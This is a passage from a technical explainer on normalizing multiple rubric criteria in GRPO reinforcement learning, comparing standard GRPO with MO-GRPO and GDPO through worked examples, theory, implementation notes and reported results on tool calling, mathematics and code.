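Small variance means that a criterion has little room to improve only when its pass rate is near the top of the range. A criterion with a pass rate of 5% has the same variance as one at 95%, but it has 0.95 left to gain. Centre-only GRPO gives both a small push, so a criterion that the model has barely begun to learn can stay behind for a long time. Bay and Yearick's simulation shows this effect with 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single parameter. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start had an average success rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. Each prompt learned independently, a favourable condition that doesn't hold for criteria in the same rubric.

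Equal influence also doesn't guarantee that a hard criterion keeps up with an easier one early in training. When Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with equal weights for correctness and staying under a length limit, the length reward reached its maximum within roughly 100 steps while correctness fell. This happened under both standard GRPO and their per-criterion method, although correctness recovered better under theirs.

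Spread also depends on units that nobody chose to reflect importance. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling task, the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. The centre-only runs scored about as well on correctness as the per-criterion method, but ended with 0% of responses in the correct format. The difference in range can't fully explain this, because standard GRPO has the same balance between criteria within each group and reached 76%. Another plausible cause is the groups in which all responses tie on correctness. In those groups, standard GRPO divides by a small standard deviation, so a difference in format produces a full-strength update.

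Noise can also produce spread. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 actions with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. All three rewards had nearly the same average for any given action, so they offered about equal room for improvement. The noisiest reward dominated the advantage, and standard and centre-only GRPO learned the other two slowly or not at all.

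A rare failure may also be far more serious than its share of the total suggests. Raising the share of responses that include the bleach warning from 95% to 100% adds only 0.05 to the expected total, which is the right value only if the stated weight reflects the harm of omitting the warning. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses gating to stop responses from making up for essential failures elsewhere. A response gets zero if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them.

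Per-criterion normalization is a poor substitute for this because it adds the same weight to every criterion with a 95% pass rate, whether the criterion concerns toxic fumes or bullet points.

### Normalization as an adaptive step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division on different grounds in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They keep the average pass rate as the objective and treat the standard deviation as a guide to step size. A long step overshoots where curvature is high, meaning that the gradient changes quickly as the parameters move, so a standard choice is to make the step size inversely proportional to curvature.

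Their proof links curvature to the spread of rewards. The curvature of a prompt's pass rate is at most a constant times the variance of its reward and, within the distance that one update covers, at most a constant times the standard deviation at the starting point. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore lengthens the steps on prompts where the objective is nearly flat and shortens them where it curves sharply. The convergence guarantee is better than the one for centre-only updates if 2.5 times the average standard deviation, taken over prompts and training steps, is below 1, which requires an average below 0.4. In three runs, 2.5 times the average ended between 0.28 and 0.47, but it was already below 1 early in training, when the methods still performed alike, so meeting the condition does not guarantee a visible gain.

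The assumptions are strong. The reward is pass or fail, each question has exactly one correct response, the updates use exact gradients and variances, and the model is log-linear, meaning it scores each response with fixed features and adjustable coefficients. The guarantee for GRPO also requires that learning from one prompt doesn't affect any other, but Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly independent at the start of training and became increasingly coupled.

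Their experiments partly support this. On the harder of two subsets of grade-school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 87.1% accuracy with division by each group's standard deviation, 85.3% with a batch-wide divisor and 84.2% with centring alone, averaged over three runs. The three methods showed no clear difference on a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems. Ge and colleagues attribute this partly to the group size, because with eight responses per prompt, dividing by the group's standard deviation can weight one prompt at most 1.5 times as heavily as another, provided both prompts have both correct and incorrect responses.

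This account justifies dividing the total reward by its standard deviation better than it justifies dividing each criterion by its own standard deviation. It compares prompts, whose gradients can be nearly independent, whereas the criteria of a rubric score the same responses and often affect the probabilities of the same words. It also assumes a single correct response, but many different responses can satisfy a criterion such as the bleach warning. When criteria conflict, giving each its own step size changes the compromise between them as well as the speed of learning, so per-criterion normalization is not a neutral way to learn faster.

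### Four causes of a small spread

What to do about a particular criterion depends on why its scores vary so little. The logs described earlier, plus some repeated scoring, are usually enough to tell four possible causes apart.

| Cause | How to recognize it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The criterion uses much of its own range, but other criteria have wider ranges | Rescale it or normalize it separately, unless the stated weights already allow for the ranges |
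| Success | Nearly every response passes | Leave the variance alone; refine the criterion if real differences remain, and gate it if a rare failure is serious |
| Failure by every response | Nearly every response fails | Make the behaviour reachable through partial credit, hints or easier prompts |
| A judge that cannot tell responses apart | Scores cluster although a more careful judge finds consistent differences, or repeated scoring changes them as much as switching responses does | Repair or remove the criterion before giving it more influence |

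To check whether a criterion dominates because of its scale, the developer can divide its standard deviation by the largest standard deviation its range allows. In a group of eight, this maximum is 5.35 for grades from 0 to 10 and 0.53 for pass/fail scores. In the tile example, quality reaches 46% of its maximum, the warning 66% and layout 100%. Quality therefore varies least relative to its range and dominates only because its range is larger. Whether that is a fault depends on what the author meant by equal weights. If one point of quality was supposed to matter as much as the warning, the sum is correct. If the three criteria were supposed to matter equally, the sum is wrong, and normalizing each criterion separately would make the warning worth almost seven points of quality in this group.

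A criterion's low influence is usually harmless when nearly all responses already meet it. The developer can keep the criterion, which still requires judge calls but regains influence as soon as some responses fail it. *EvoRubric* (2026) instead removes criteria once all responses show the desired behaviour. This makes room for more useful criteria, but risks leaving nothing to penalize the model if it later stops showing that behaviour.

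If all the responses pass a criterion but still differ in quality, finer criteria can restore a signal. *RuACT* has a model propose narrower "child" criteria from the prompt and the original criterion, without seeing the responses. It then tests them on the current group and keeps up to three that some responses pass and others fail. The children share the original criterion's weight, so adding them doesn't increase the total stated weight.

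When every response fails, there is much room for improvement but no correct response to reinforce, and further sampling may not produce one. In Bay and Yearick's mathematics data, the model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems. Davis and Recht stress that training can't progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

A more promising approach is to reward partial progress. *ARBOR* (2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching, adding rubric scores for the search process to a reward based only on the final answer. The share of groups with uniformly wrong answers and no reward spread fell by 54–61%, compared with 18–31% for uniformly correct groups. Once a few responses begin to pass a criterion, dividing by its standard deviation gives that criterion some extra weight while its headroom is large.

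The judge needs checking even when pass rates seem to explain a criterion's spread, since coarse scoring can make responses look equally good. If a second judge with a finer scale finds consistent differences between the responses, the criterion needs better scoring. If the same judge gives a response different scores when it scores it again, much of the spread may be noise, which per-criterion normalization would scale up. A large spread doesn't prove that a criterion is good, either. *EvoRubric* points out that a criterion can separate responses and still encode a requirement that the task doesn't support.

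## How MO-GRPO and GDPO normalize each criterion

MO-GRPO and GDPO remove differences in scale by standardizing each criterion within the group before adding the criteria together. Ichihara and colleagues published MO-GRPO in September 2025. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA released GDPO in January 2026 and presented it at ICML that year. The two methods differ in what they do with the standardized values.

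### The steps

Both methods leave the rest of GRPO alone and replace only the calculation of the advantage:

1. Sample $G$ responses to a prompt and have the judge score each one on all $K$ criteria, as in standard GRPO.
2. Compute the mean $m_k$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each criterion's scores within the group.
3. Replace every score with its standardized score, $z_{k,i} = (s_{k,i} - m_k)/\sigma_k$.
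4. Add up each response's standardized scores. MO-GRPO gives them equal coefficients and uses the sum as the advantage. GDPO multiplies each one by the criterion's stated weight first.
5. In GDPO only, subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

MO-GRPO's advantage is therefore

$$A_i^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{k,i},$$

and GDPO's is

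$$S_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, z_{k,i}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{S_i - \operatorname{mean}_B(S)}{\operatorname{sd}_B(S) + \epsilon},$$

where $B$ stands for all the responses in the batch, from every group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Ichihara and colleagues list the equal coefficients among the limitations of MO-GRPO. They propose adding weights but leave the choice to future work. Equal coefficients are reasonable if the criteria matter equally and only their scales differ, but not if one criterion concerns safety and another style, or if some reward models are less reliable than others.

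Within a single group, standardizing amounts to summing the raw scores with new weights:

$$S_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\, s_{k,i} - \text{constant}.$$

In the tile example, one point of quality now counts 0.41, including the warning counts 2.83, and a clear layout counts 1.87. These values will differ in the next group because its spreads will differ. The effective weights now have the same proportions as the stated weights, because every criterion that varies has the same spread after step 3. A stated weight therefore sets the value of one standard deviation on a criterion.

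### The tile example under per-criterion normalization

| | Resp. 1 | Resp. 2 | Resp. 3 | Resp. 4 | Resp. 5 | Resp. 6 | Resp. 7 | Resp. 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, standardized | −1.43 | +1.02 | −0.20 | +1.43 | −1.02 | +0.61 | −0.61 | +0.20 |
| Safety warning, standardized | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 | −2.47 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Clear layout, standardized | +0.94 | −0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
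| Sum (MO-GRPO advantage) | −0.14 | +0.44 | +1.09 | −1.98 | +0.27 | +0.03 | +0.68 | −0.38 |
| Standard GRPO advantage | −1.59 | +1.18 | +0.07 | +1.18 | −1.04 | +0.62 | −0.48 | +0.07 |

Response 4, the one without the bleach warning, falls from a tie for first place to last. Response 3 takes first place with a middling quality grade of 5, the warning and a clear layout. Response 2 has the warning and a quality grade of 8, but it comes third because its layout is unclear. A clear layout counts as much as 4.6 points of quality in this group, so response 7, with a clear layout and a grade of 4, ranks above response 2.

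The correlations with the advantage all change sign:

| Criterion | Sum-then-normalize | Per-criterion normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.98 | −0.49 |
| Safety warning | −0.47 | +0.87 |
| Clear layout | −0.81 | +0.55 |

Putting the criteria on an equal scale doesn't mean that the update raises all of them. On this group, standard GRPO would train the model to give better answers with fewer warnings and worse layouts, while per-criterion normalization would train it to give worse answers with more warnings and clearer layouts.

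Theorem 2 in Ichihara and colleagues' paper explains the negative figure for quality. The correlation between a criterion and the MO-GRPO advantage is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(s_k, A^{\text{MO}}) = \frac{1 + Z_k}{\sqrt{K + Y}},$$

where $Z_k$ is the sum of criterion $k$'s correlations with the other criteria and $Y$ is the sum of $Z_k$ over all criteria. Quality has a correlation of −0.58 with the warning and −0.87 with layout, so its numerator is −0.45. The denominator is 0.92, which gives −0.49. The other two criteria correlate positively with each other, at 0.38, and together they outvote quality.

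If no two criteria are correlated, $Z_k$ and $Y$ are zero and every criterion has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is 0.58 for three criteria and 0.32 for ten. Ichihara and colleagues conclude from this corollary that all criteria have roughly the same influence. With two criteria, the influence is always equal, whatever their correlation $\rho$, because $Z_k = \rho$ for both. Both have a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage, which is never negative. With three or more, a criterion that conflicts with the rest can have a negative correlation with the advantage, as quality does here. Ichihara and colleagues use two criteria in all their language-model experiments, and they list the lack of real-world tests with three or more as a limitation.

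Two criteria can still cancel each other out. When their correlation $\rho$ is −1, one criterion's standardized scores are the negatives of the other's, so the advantages are all zero. Ichihara and colleagues tracked $\rho$ between accuracy and readability while training a model to translate from English to Japanese. The correlation was negative but stayed far from −1, and it weakened as training went on.

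In general, the correlations of all the criteria with the MO-GRPO advantage add up to $\sqrt{K+Y}$, the largest sum that any advantages for the same group can give. In the tile example, the average correlation is 0.31, against −0.10 under standard GRPO. Per-criterion normalization therefore maximizes the average correlation, but it does not prevent an individual criterion from having a low correlation.

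Raising a stated weight can protect one criterion. Under GDPO, with the other two weights at 1, quality's correlation in this group is positive only if its stated weight is above 1.45. At 1.5, the correlations are 0.06 for quality, 0.63 for the warning and 0.08 for layout. This group gives the model very little signal for improving quality and layout together, whatever the weights.

Like the paper's Theorem 1, Theorem 2 assumes an infinitely large group, but it holds exactly in a group of eight if the group's own statistics replace the true ones. $K$ must then count only the criteria that vary within the group. If six of a rubric's ten criteria are saturated in a group and the other four are uncorrelated, each of those four has a correlation of 0.50 with the advantage, not the 0.32 that $K = 10$ would give.

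### Invariance to rescaling

Proposition 1 in the same paper concerns changes of scale. If a criterion's scores change from $s$ to $as + b$, with $a$ positive, the group mean becomes $am_k + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma_k$, so the standardized scores do not change. Dividing the quality grades by 10, which moved response 4 from joint first to last under standard GRPO, therefore has no effect under MO-GRPO or GDPO.

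This result holds even for small groups, and $a$ and $b$ can differ between prompts because each group is normalized with its own mean and standard deviation. Ichihara and colleagues see the main benefit in learned reward models, whose scale is often unclear or varies with the input. A developer can combine such models without first working out how many points on one are worth a point on another.

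The same property erases any importance that a rubric's author expresses through points. If the judge records a nine-point criterion as 0 or 9, its standardized scores are the same as if the judge had recorded 0 or 1. The nine has to go into the stated weight, which GDPO applies after standardizing. For a negative criterion, the simplest way is to score the bad behaviour as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and to put the minus sign and the size of the penalty into the weight.

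The invariance also holds only for linear changes. Squaring the quality grades, or converting them to pass/fail with a pass mark of 6, would change the standardized scores, so developers who use these methods still have to decide how large the differences between grades should be relative to each other.

### What the batch step does

The sums $S_i$ get larger as a rubric gets longer. Their variance within a group is

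$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \sum_k w_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j w_k\, \rho_{jk},$$

so with equal weights of 1 and uncorrelated criteria, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{K}$, which is 1.7 for three criteria and 3.2 for ten. Liu and colleagues added the batch step to remove this growth. *APE*, a 2026 paper on models that improve prompts for image generation and editing, gives the same reason. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO in place of GRPO when training has several rewards, especially when a vision-language model scores test points.

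Only the division in GDPO's batch-level normalization changes the advantages. The batch mean it subtracts is already zero, because each criterion's standardized scores add up to zero in every group.

Some training runs failed to converge when Liu and colleagues removed the batch step. Appendix A of their paper plots the training curves but does not analyze why the runs failed. The step uses the same divisor for every response in the batch, so it cannot change the balance between criteria or between prompts. It works like an automatic adjustment of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. The failures therefore probably came from updates that were too large or too uneven in size, and a lower learning rate might have prevented some of them. MO-GRPO trains without a batch step, but in its language-model experiments the sum of two standardized scores could never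 have a standard deviation above 2.

Because the divisor is shared, groups keep their different spreads. With three equally weighted criteria, their sum has a standard deviation of 3 if the criteria agree perfectly, 1.73 if they are uncorrelated and 0.92 in the tile group, where they conflict. A group in which the criteria agree therefore has more influence on the update. Standard GRPO does the reverse, because conflict shrinks its divisor.

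The extreme case is a group whose totals almost tie because the criteria offset each other. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a source of instability, because the divisor approaches zero and noise turns into large advantages. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) has a setting with three responses and two criteria scored from 0 to 1, where two of the responses have fixed scores of (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). If the third scores 0.5 on both criteria, the totals are 1.05, 1.00 and 1.00. Standard GRPO turns this 0.05 difference into advantages of +1.15, −0.58 and −0.58. Standardizing each criterion before summing gives +0.03, +0.03 and −0.05, which better reflects that the three responses are about equally good.

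GDPO can enlarge advantages in a different way, through its batch step. Suppose a batch contains 25 groups of eight, and the only variation comes from one response that fails one criterion. That response has a standardized score of −2.47, the lowest possible in a group of eight. The standard deviation over the batch is only 0.19, so dividing by it gives an advantage of −13.2. Real batches contain much more variation, but as more criteria saturate during training, the batch step increases the influence of those that still vary.

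### Does summing first merge different responses?

Liu and colleagues mainly stress a different argument. Their example has two responses and two pass/fail criteria, so each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. Standard GRPO gives the pairs of totals (0,1), (0,2) and (1,2) the same advantages, −0.7071 and 0.7071, and gives ties zero. GDPO, before its batch step, gives −0.7071 and 0.7071 for (0,1) but −1.4142 and 1.4142 for (0,2). They argue that (0,2) should produce the stronger signal because one response meets both criteria and the other meets neither.

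In this example, the advantages merge only because GRPO divides the total by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues note that centre-only GRPO, which skips this division, gives advantages of ±0.5 for (0,1) and ±1 for (0,2). They argue for standardizing each criterion because, with larger groups and longer rubrics, it keeps far more advantage values distinct than removing the division does.

They extend the example to three responses that each have a total of 1. Standard GRPO gives all of them zero. The January 2026 version of the paper says that the totals may hide different patterns such as $r_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $r_2 = (0,0,1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the three responses on each criterion, and that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. It would not, if the weights are equal:

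| | Resp. 1 | Resp. 2 | Resp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$, standardized | +0.577 | +0.577 | −1.155 |
| $r_2$, standardized | −0.577 | −0.577 | +1.155 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two criteria, the standardized scores cancel whenever all totals in the group are equal, because each response's score on one criterion is then a constant minus its score on the other. They would not fully cancel if the stated weights were unequal, but then the weighted totals would differ under standard GRPO as well.

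The effect that Liu and colleagues describe does occur with three criteria. Suppose four responses score (1,1,0,0) on the first criterion, (0,0,1,0) on the second and (0,0,0,1) on the third. Each response passes exactly one criterion, so all the totals are 1 and standard GRPO learns nothing. The sums of standardized scores are −0.134 for responses 1 and 2 and +0.134 for responses 3 and 4. Per-criterion normalization gives higher sums to the responses whose pass is rarer, because passing a criterion instead of failing it raises a response's standardized score by $1/\sigma_k$, which is 2.00 if one response in four passes and 1.73 if two do.

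Whether that preference is right depends on the rubric. If the rubric weights the three criteria equally, the four responses are equally good under it, and zero advantages follow it exactly. A rare pass may deserve extra reinforcement if the model is only beginning to learn the behaviour. But the formula also boosts criteria that responses rarely fail, so a criterion that seven of eight responses already meet gets the same boost as one that only one of eight meets.

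In their lay summary for ICML, Liu and colleagues say that GRPO can give identical scores to an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one. In a group of two, GDPO does the same, because the standardized scores cancel. In a larger group, it breaks the tie in favour of the response that passes the criterion with the smaller spread. Suppose that two of eight responses are correct and seven of eight are short enough. Being correct then raises a response's summed score by 2.16 and being short raises it by 2.83, so the brief wrong answer beats the accurate long one by 0.67. A developer who cares more about accuracy would be better off with the tie, but could solve the problem under either method by raising the stated weight of accuracy.

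Ye and colleagues' proof that equal totals get equal advantages also covers continuous scores. In their setting with two fixed responses, a third response gets an advantage of −0.58 whether it scores (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1). Per-criterion normalization separates the two cases only slightly, with sums of −0.05 and +0.01.

A sum of standardized scores is still a weighted sum, so it can produce ties. For pass/fail criteria, ties are rarer than with equal weights, because equal weights give whole-number totals that often coincide, while factors like 2.83 and 1.87 give totals that seldom do. Any slightly uneven weights have the same effect. In the tile example, standard GRPO gives eight responses six different advantages. With stated weights of 1.1 for the warning and 0.9 for layout, it gives eight different ones, but no advantage changes by more than 0.04, so the update is practically the same.

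Standardizing each criterion can also produce the same advantages in cases that summing the raw rewards would distinguish. Suppose one of two responses has the bleach warning but a lower quality grade. Whether the grades are 5 and 6 or 0 and 10, the standardized scores cancel and both advantages are zero, because a standardized score in a group of two shows only which response scored higher. Standard GRPO also gives zero in the first case, but in the second it gives the response graded 10 a much higher advantage. Larger groups keep more information about the size of the gaps, but standardizing each criterion still discards one scale per criterion, while standard GRPO discards only the scale of the total.

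The number of distinct advantages is therefore a poor measure of signal quality, which depends on whether the advantages put the responses in the right order and at sensible distances. The better argument for per-criterion normalization is that it corrects for arbitrary differences in scale between criteria.

### Implementing it

Liu and colleagues publish GDPO code for the training libraries verl, TRL and NeMo-RL. Their project page shows the change to TRL, which replaces about a dozen lines. The original code multiplies each criterion's scores by its stated weight, adds them and normalizes the total. The new code standardizes each criterion's scores within the group before applying the weights, then adds them and normalizes the total over the batch.

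TRL's `scale_rewards` setting doesn't normalize each criterion. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation page, it can turn off division by the group's standard deviation or divide by the batch's instead. Both options apply to the total reward, so they leave the balance between criteria unchanged.

Training usually runs on several processors, and the responses to one prompt may be spread across them. Both versions of the code therefore collect all the scores before computing any statistics. Otherwise, each processor would compute a mean and standard deviation from only part of the group.

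**Constant criteria.** When every response in a group gets the same score on a criterion, the standard deviation is zero, so the published code adds 0.0001 to each criterion's standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The deviations from the mean are also zero, so the criterion contributes nothing. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* relies on the same constant to stabilize criteria that are nearly constant within a group, but the constant only works for those that are exactly constant. If seven responses score 1.00 and one scores 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.0035, and the lower response's normalized score is −2.41 with the constant and −2.47 without it. A larger minimum for the divisor would have more effect but would make the normalization less invariant to rescaling.

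**Missing scores.** A score may be missing because the judge's reply was unreadable or the criterion didn't apply. In the two published implementations, Ichihara and colleagues leave missing scores out of the mean, the standard deviation and the sum, which treats the response as average on that criterion, while Liu and colleagues replace a missing score with 0 before standardizing. That 0 counts as a failure on a pass/fail criterion and as the midpoint of a reward scale that runs from −3 to 3.

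The difference can be large. Suppose the judge fails to return a safety score for response 1 in the tile example, which does include the warning:

| Treatment of the missing score | Response 1 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No score missing | −0.14 | −1.98 |
| Left out (MO-GRPO code) | −0.49 | −1.77 |
| Replaced with 0 (GDPO code, before the batch step) | −2.11 | −1.13 |

Counting the missing score as zero makes response 1 the worst in the group, behind the response that actually lacks the warning. TRL's original code also counts a missing score as zero, but response 1's advantage falls only from −1.59 to −1.83. If the score is left out instead, a response that would have failed gets an average score when the judge's reply is unreadable. Asking the judge again is safer than scoring the response zero or leaving the score out.

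**Gates.** A gate has to act on the raw scores. A standardized score of zero means average, so a gate that sets a score to zero after step 3 would barely penalize a response and could even help one that was below average. Ye and colleagues set their raw score for linguistic quality to zero if a caption's length falls outside a permitted range relative to a reference caption. Liu and colleagues also define their gated rewards on raw scores.

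Since standardized scores have the same spread for every criterion, a developer can shift influence between criteria by changing the weights during training. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* gradually raises the weight of its knowledge-graph reward. With raw scores, the effect of the same schedule would also depend on how the spreads of the rewards changed.

**Rubrics that differ by prompt.** The published code takes a table with one column per criterion and one fixed weight per column, which suits rewards that apply to every prompt, such as correctness and format. If each prompt has its own rubric, column 3 may hold a safety criterion for one prompt and a layout criterion for the next. The standardization still works because it only compares responses to the same prompt. The developer can make the table as wide as the longest rubric and leave the spare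 columns empty. Either treatment of missing scores then gives those columns zero influence. The weights have to come from each prompt's rubric instead of a single list.

Rubric length also starts to matter. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics have 7 to 20 items. If all the criteria vary, are uncorrelated and have equal weights, the sums for the longest rubrics have a standard deviation 1.7 times that of the shortest, and the batch step preserves this ratio. Dividing the weights by their sum, which makes no difference under standard GRPO, overcorrects and gives the shortest rubrics 1.7 times the influence of the longest. Dividing the weights by the square root of the sum of their squares gives them equal influence under these assumptions. In practice, many criteria are saturated in a given group, so the number that vary matters more than rubric length. A developer who wants prompts to count equally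 can instead divide each group's sums by their own standard deviation, as standard GRPO does with its totals, but this would again magnify small differences in groups where the criteria nearly cancel.

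## Whether separate normalization improves training results

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with standard GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and code. GDPO usually scored higher, with the largest gains on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and much smaller gains on larger ones. Tests by others were less favourable. On a code task with seven rewards, the two methods scored almost the same at three of four model sizes, and a practitioner who built a similar method abandoned it after four failed runs.

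A difference in results between GRPO and GDPO could have causes other than the balance between criteria, because GDPO's batch-wide divisor also changes how much each prompt counts and how large the updates are. If all responses tie in half of a batch's groups, the standard deviation of GRPO's advantages over the batch is about 30% lower than if no group is fully tied, whereas GDPO rescales every batch to the same standard deviation.

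### Tool calling

In this task, the model reads a user's request and a list of software tools, then writes the tool calls needed. The pass/fail format reward checks that the response has the required parts in the right order. The correctness reward, which ranges from −3 to 3, measures how well tool names, parameter names and parameter values match a reference answer. Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt. They took the training settings from ToolRL, an earlier project that used GRPO, so any bias in the settings should favour GRPO. The scores below are averages over five training runs. Accuracy is measured on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark.

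| Method | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: correct format | 3B: accuracy | 3B: correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Standard GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Centre-only GRPO | 29.3% | 0% | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO leads on every measure, but its lead shrinks on the larger model, from 2.6 to 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and from 4.3 to 0.6 in format. The accuracy figure averages three kinds of test. For the 1.5B model, GDPO's lead over GRPO is largest on the "live" tests, at 55.4% against 50.6%. Every model scores below 5% on conversations with several turns. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the benchmark averages vary between runs, but they plot this variation for the training rewards. The number of steps needed to learn the format varied more between runs under GDPO than under GRPO.

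The difference in reward scale alone could explain much of the format gain. If responses vary over the same fraction of each reward's range, correctness has six times the effective weight of format under GRPO and equal weight under GDPO. Dividing the correctness reward by six would give GRPO the same balance, but none of the three trained methods in the table does that. Standardizing also gives extra weight to extreme pass rates, but only up to about 8% in groups of four, so the change in scale probably had the larger effect.

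The accuracy gain is harder to explain by scale, because GDPO lowers the relative weight of correctness. It doesn't come from better formatting either, since the benchmark evidently accepts correct calls in the wrong format. The centre-only models got every format wrong and still reached 29.3% accuracy.

The gap between GDPO and GRPO may arise partly because GDPO changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose that only format varies in one group, while format and correctness both vary in another and are uncorrelated. GRPO gives both groups updates of equal strength, but GDPO makes the second group's update about 1.4 times as strong, which gives more weight to prompts where the model can learn something about correctness. GDPO may also simply learn faster. Liu and colleagues observe that correctness improved faster under GDPO early on, and the run lasted only 100 steps, so the gap could narrow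 with longer training.

Groups of four also make any comparison between responses unreliable. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) measured this on similar tool-calling data. It calls a response conflicting if it is above the group average on one reward and below it on another. Keeping a response fixed and replacing the others in its group of four changed this label in 9.2% of cases with two rewards and in 15.9% with three. In groups of 64, the figures were 5.4% and 6.1%. The label depends only on centred scores, so this randomness affects both GRPO and GDPO. The paper's comparison of GRPO and GDPO can't isolate the effect of scale either, because it keeps the correctness range of −3 to 3 alongside rewards between 0 and 1.

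### Mathematics

The mathematics task avoids the problem of range because both rewards are pass or fail. A response earns one point for the right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 responses per prompt. They then tested each model on five sets of problems, drawing 16 answers per problem and allowing up to 32,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

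| Model and method | MATH | AIME | AMC | Minerva | Olympiad Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, untrained | 84.3 | 29.8 | 62.0 | 38.4 | 44.1 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GRPO | 83.6 | 23.1 | 64.5 | 43.5 | 44.3 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GDPO | 86.2 | 29.4 | 69.0 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, untrained | 93.6 | 55.4 | 82.9 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, GRPO | 94.1 | 50.2 | 83.8 | 53.2 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
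| DeepSeek-R1-7B, GDPO | 93.9 | 53.1 | 84.0 | 53.8 | 59.7 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 94.6 | 63.7 | 84.5 | 50.7 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GRPO | 93.9 | 54.6 | 85.2 | 52.4 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GDPO | 93.9 | 56.9 | 84.3 | 51.9 | 67.5 | 70.9 |

On the smallest model, GDPO is more accurate than GRPO on all five sets, by 3.2 points on average. On the two larger models, its average lead is 0.6 and 0.3 points, and it wins five of the ten comparisons, loses four and ties one. Its accuracy lead is therefore consistent only on the smallest model, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO in all settings.

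The largest gap between GDPO and GRPO is on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. The smallest model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. The larger models lost accuracy on AIME with both methods, and they lost more with GRPO. These losses accompanied training to a length limit. Before training, 91.5% of the smallest model's AIME responses exceeded 4,000 tokens. GRPO reduced that share to 10.8% and GDPO to 6.5%, so the model trained with GDPO stayed within the limit more often and lost less accuracy.

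GDPO's AIME leads of 2.9 and 2.3 points on the larger models amount to less than one problem, because the 2024 competition has 30 problems and solving one more on every attempt adds 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues describe repeated training runs only for tool calling, so there is no estimate of how much the mathematics results would vary between runs.

For the smallest model, the gap between the methods may also depend on when they were tested. The model's correctness reward under GRPO began to fall after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply, while under GDPO correctness kept improving. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's advantages are inaccurate. Since the run lasted 500 steps, the test may have measured GRPO after it had started to get worse, and a checkpoint from step 400 might have shown a smaller gap. A method that doesn't decline is still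 easier to use, because the developer doesn't have to work out when to stop training.

The evidence on length is more consistent than the evidence on accuracy. GDPO had a smaller share of overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons because it standardizes each reward separately. Suppose that in a group of 16, eight answers are correct and one response is too long. Under GRPO, exceeding the limit and answering incorrectly each lower the total reward by one point. GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, which is 0.25 for length and 0.52 for correctness, so it penalizes exceeding the limit about twice as much as a wrong answer. Both models met the limit almost all the time after the first 100 steps, and from then on GDPO penalized the rare exceptions more heavily.

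### Code with two and three rewards

For code, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems for 400 steps. The first reward is the share of test cases the program passes. The second is a length reward, given only when the program passes every test. In a second pair of runs, they added a third reward for programs that compile and run without errors. All three rewards lie between 0 and 1. The table shows averages over four test sets.

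| | Test cases passed | Over the length limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO's test-case pass rate is 2.5 points higher than GRPO's at about the same length. Adding a third reward, for errors, raises GRPO's pass rate by one point and lowers GDPO's by 1.4, which removes GDPO's lead. With all three rewards, GDPO does better than GRPO on length and errors.

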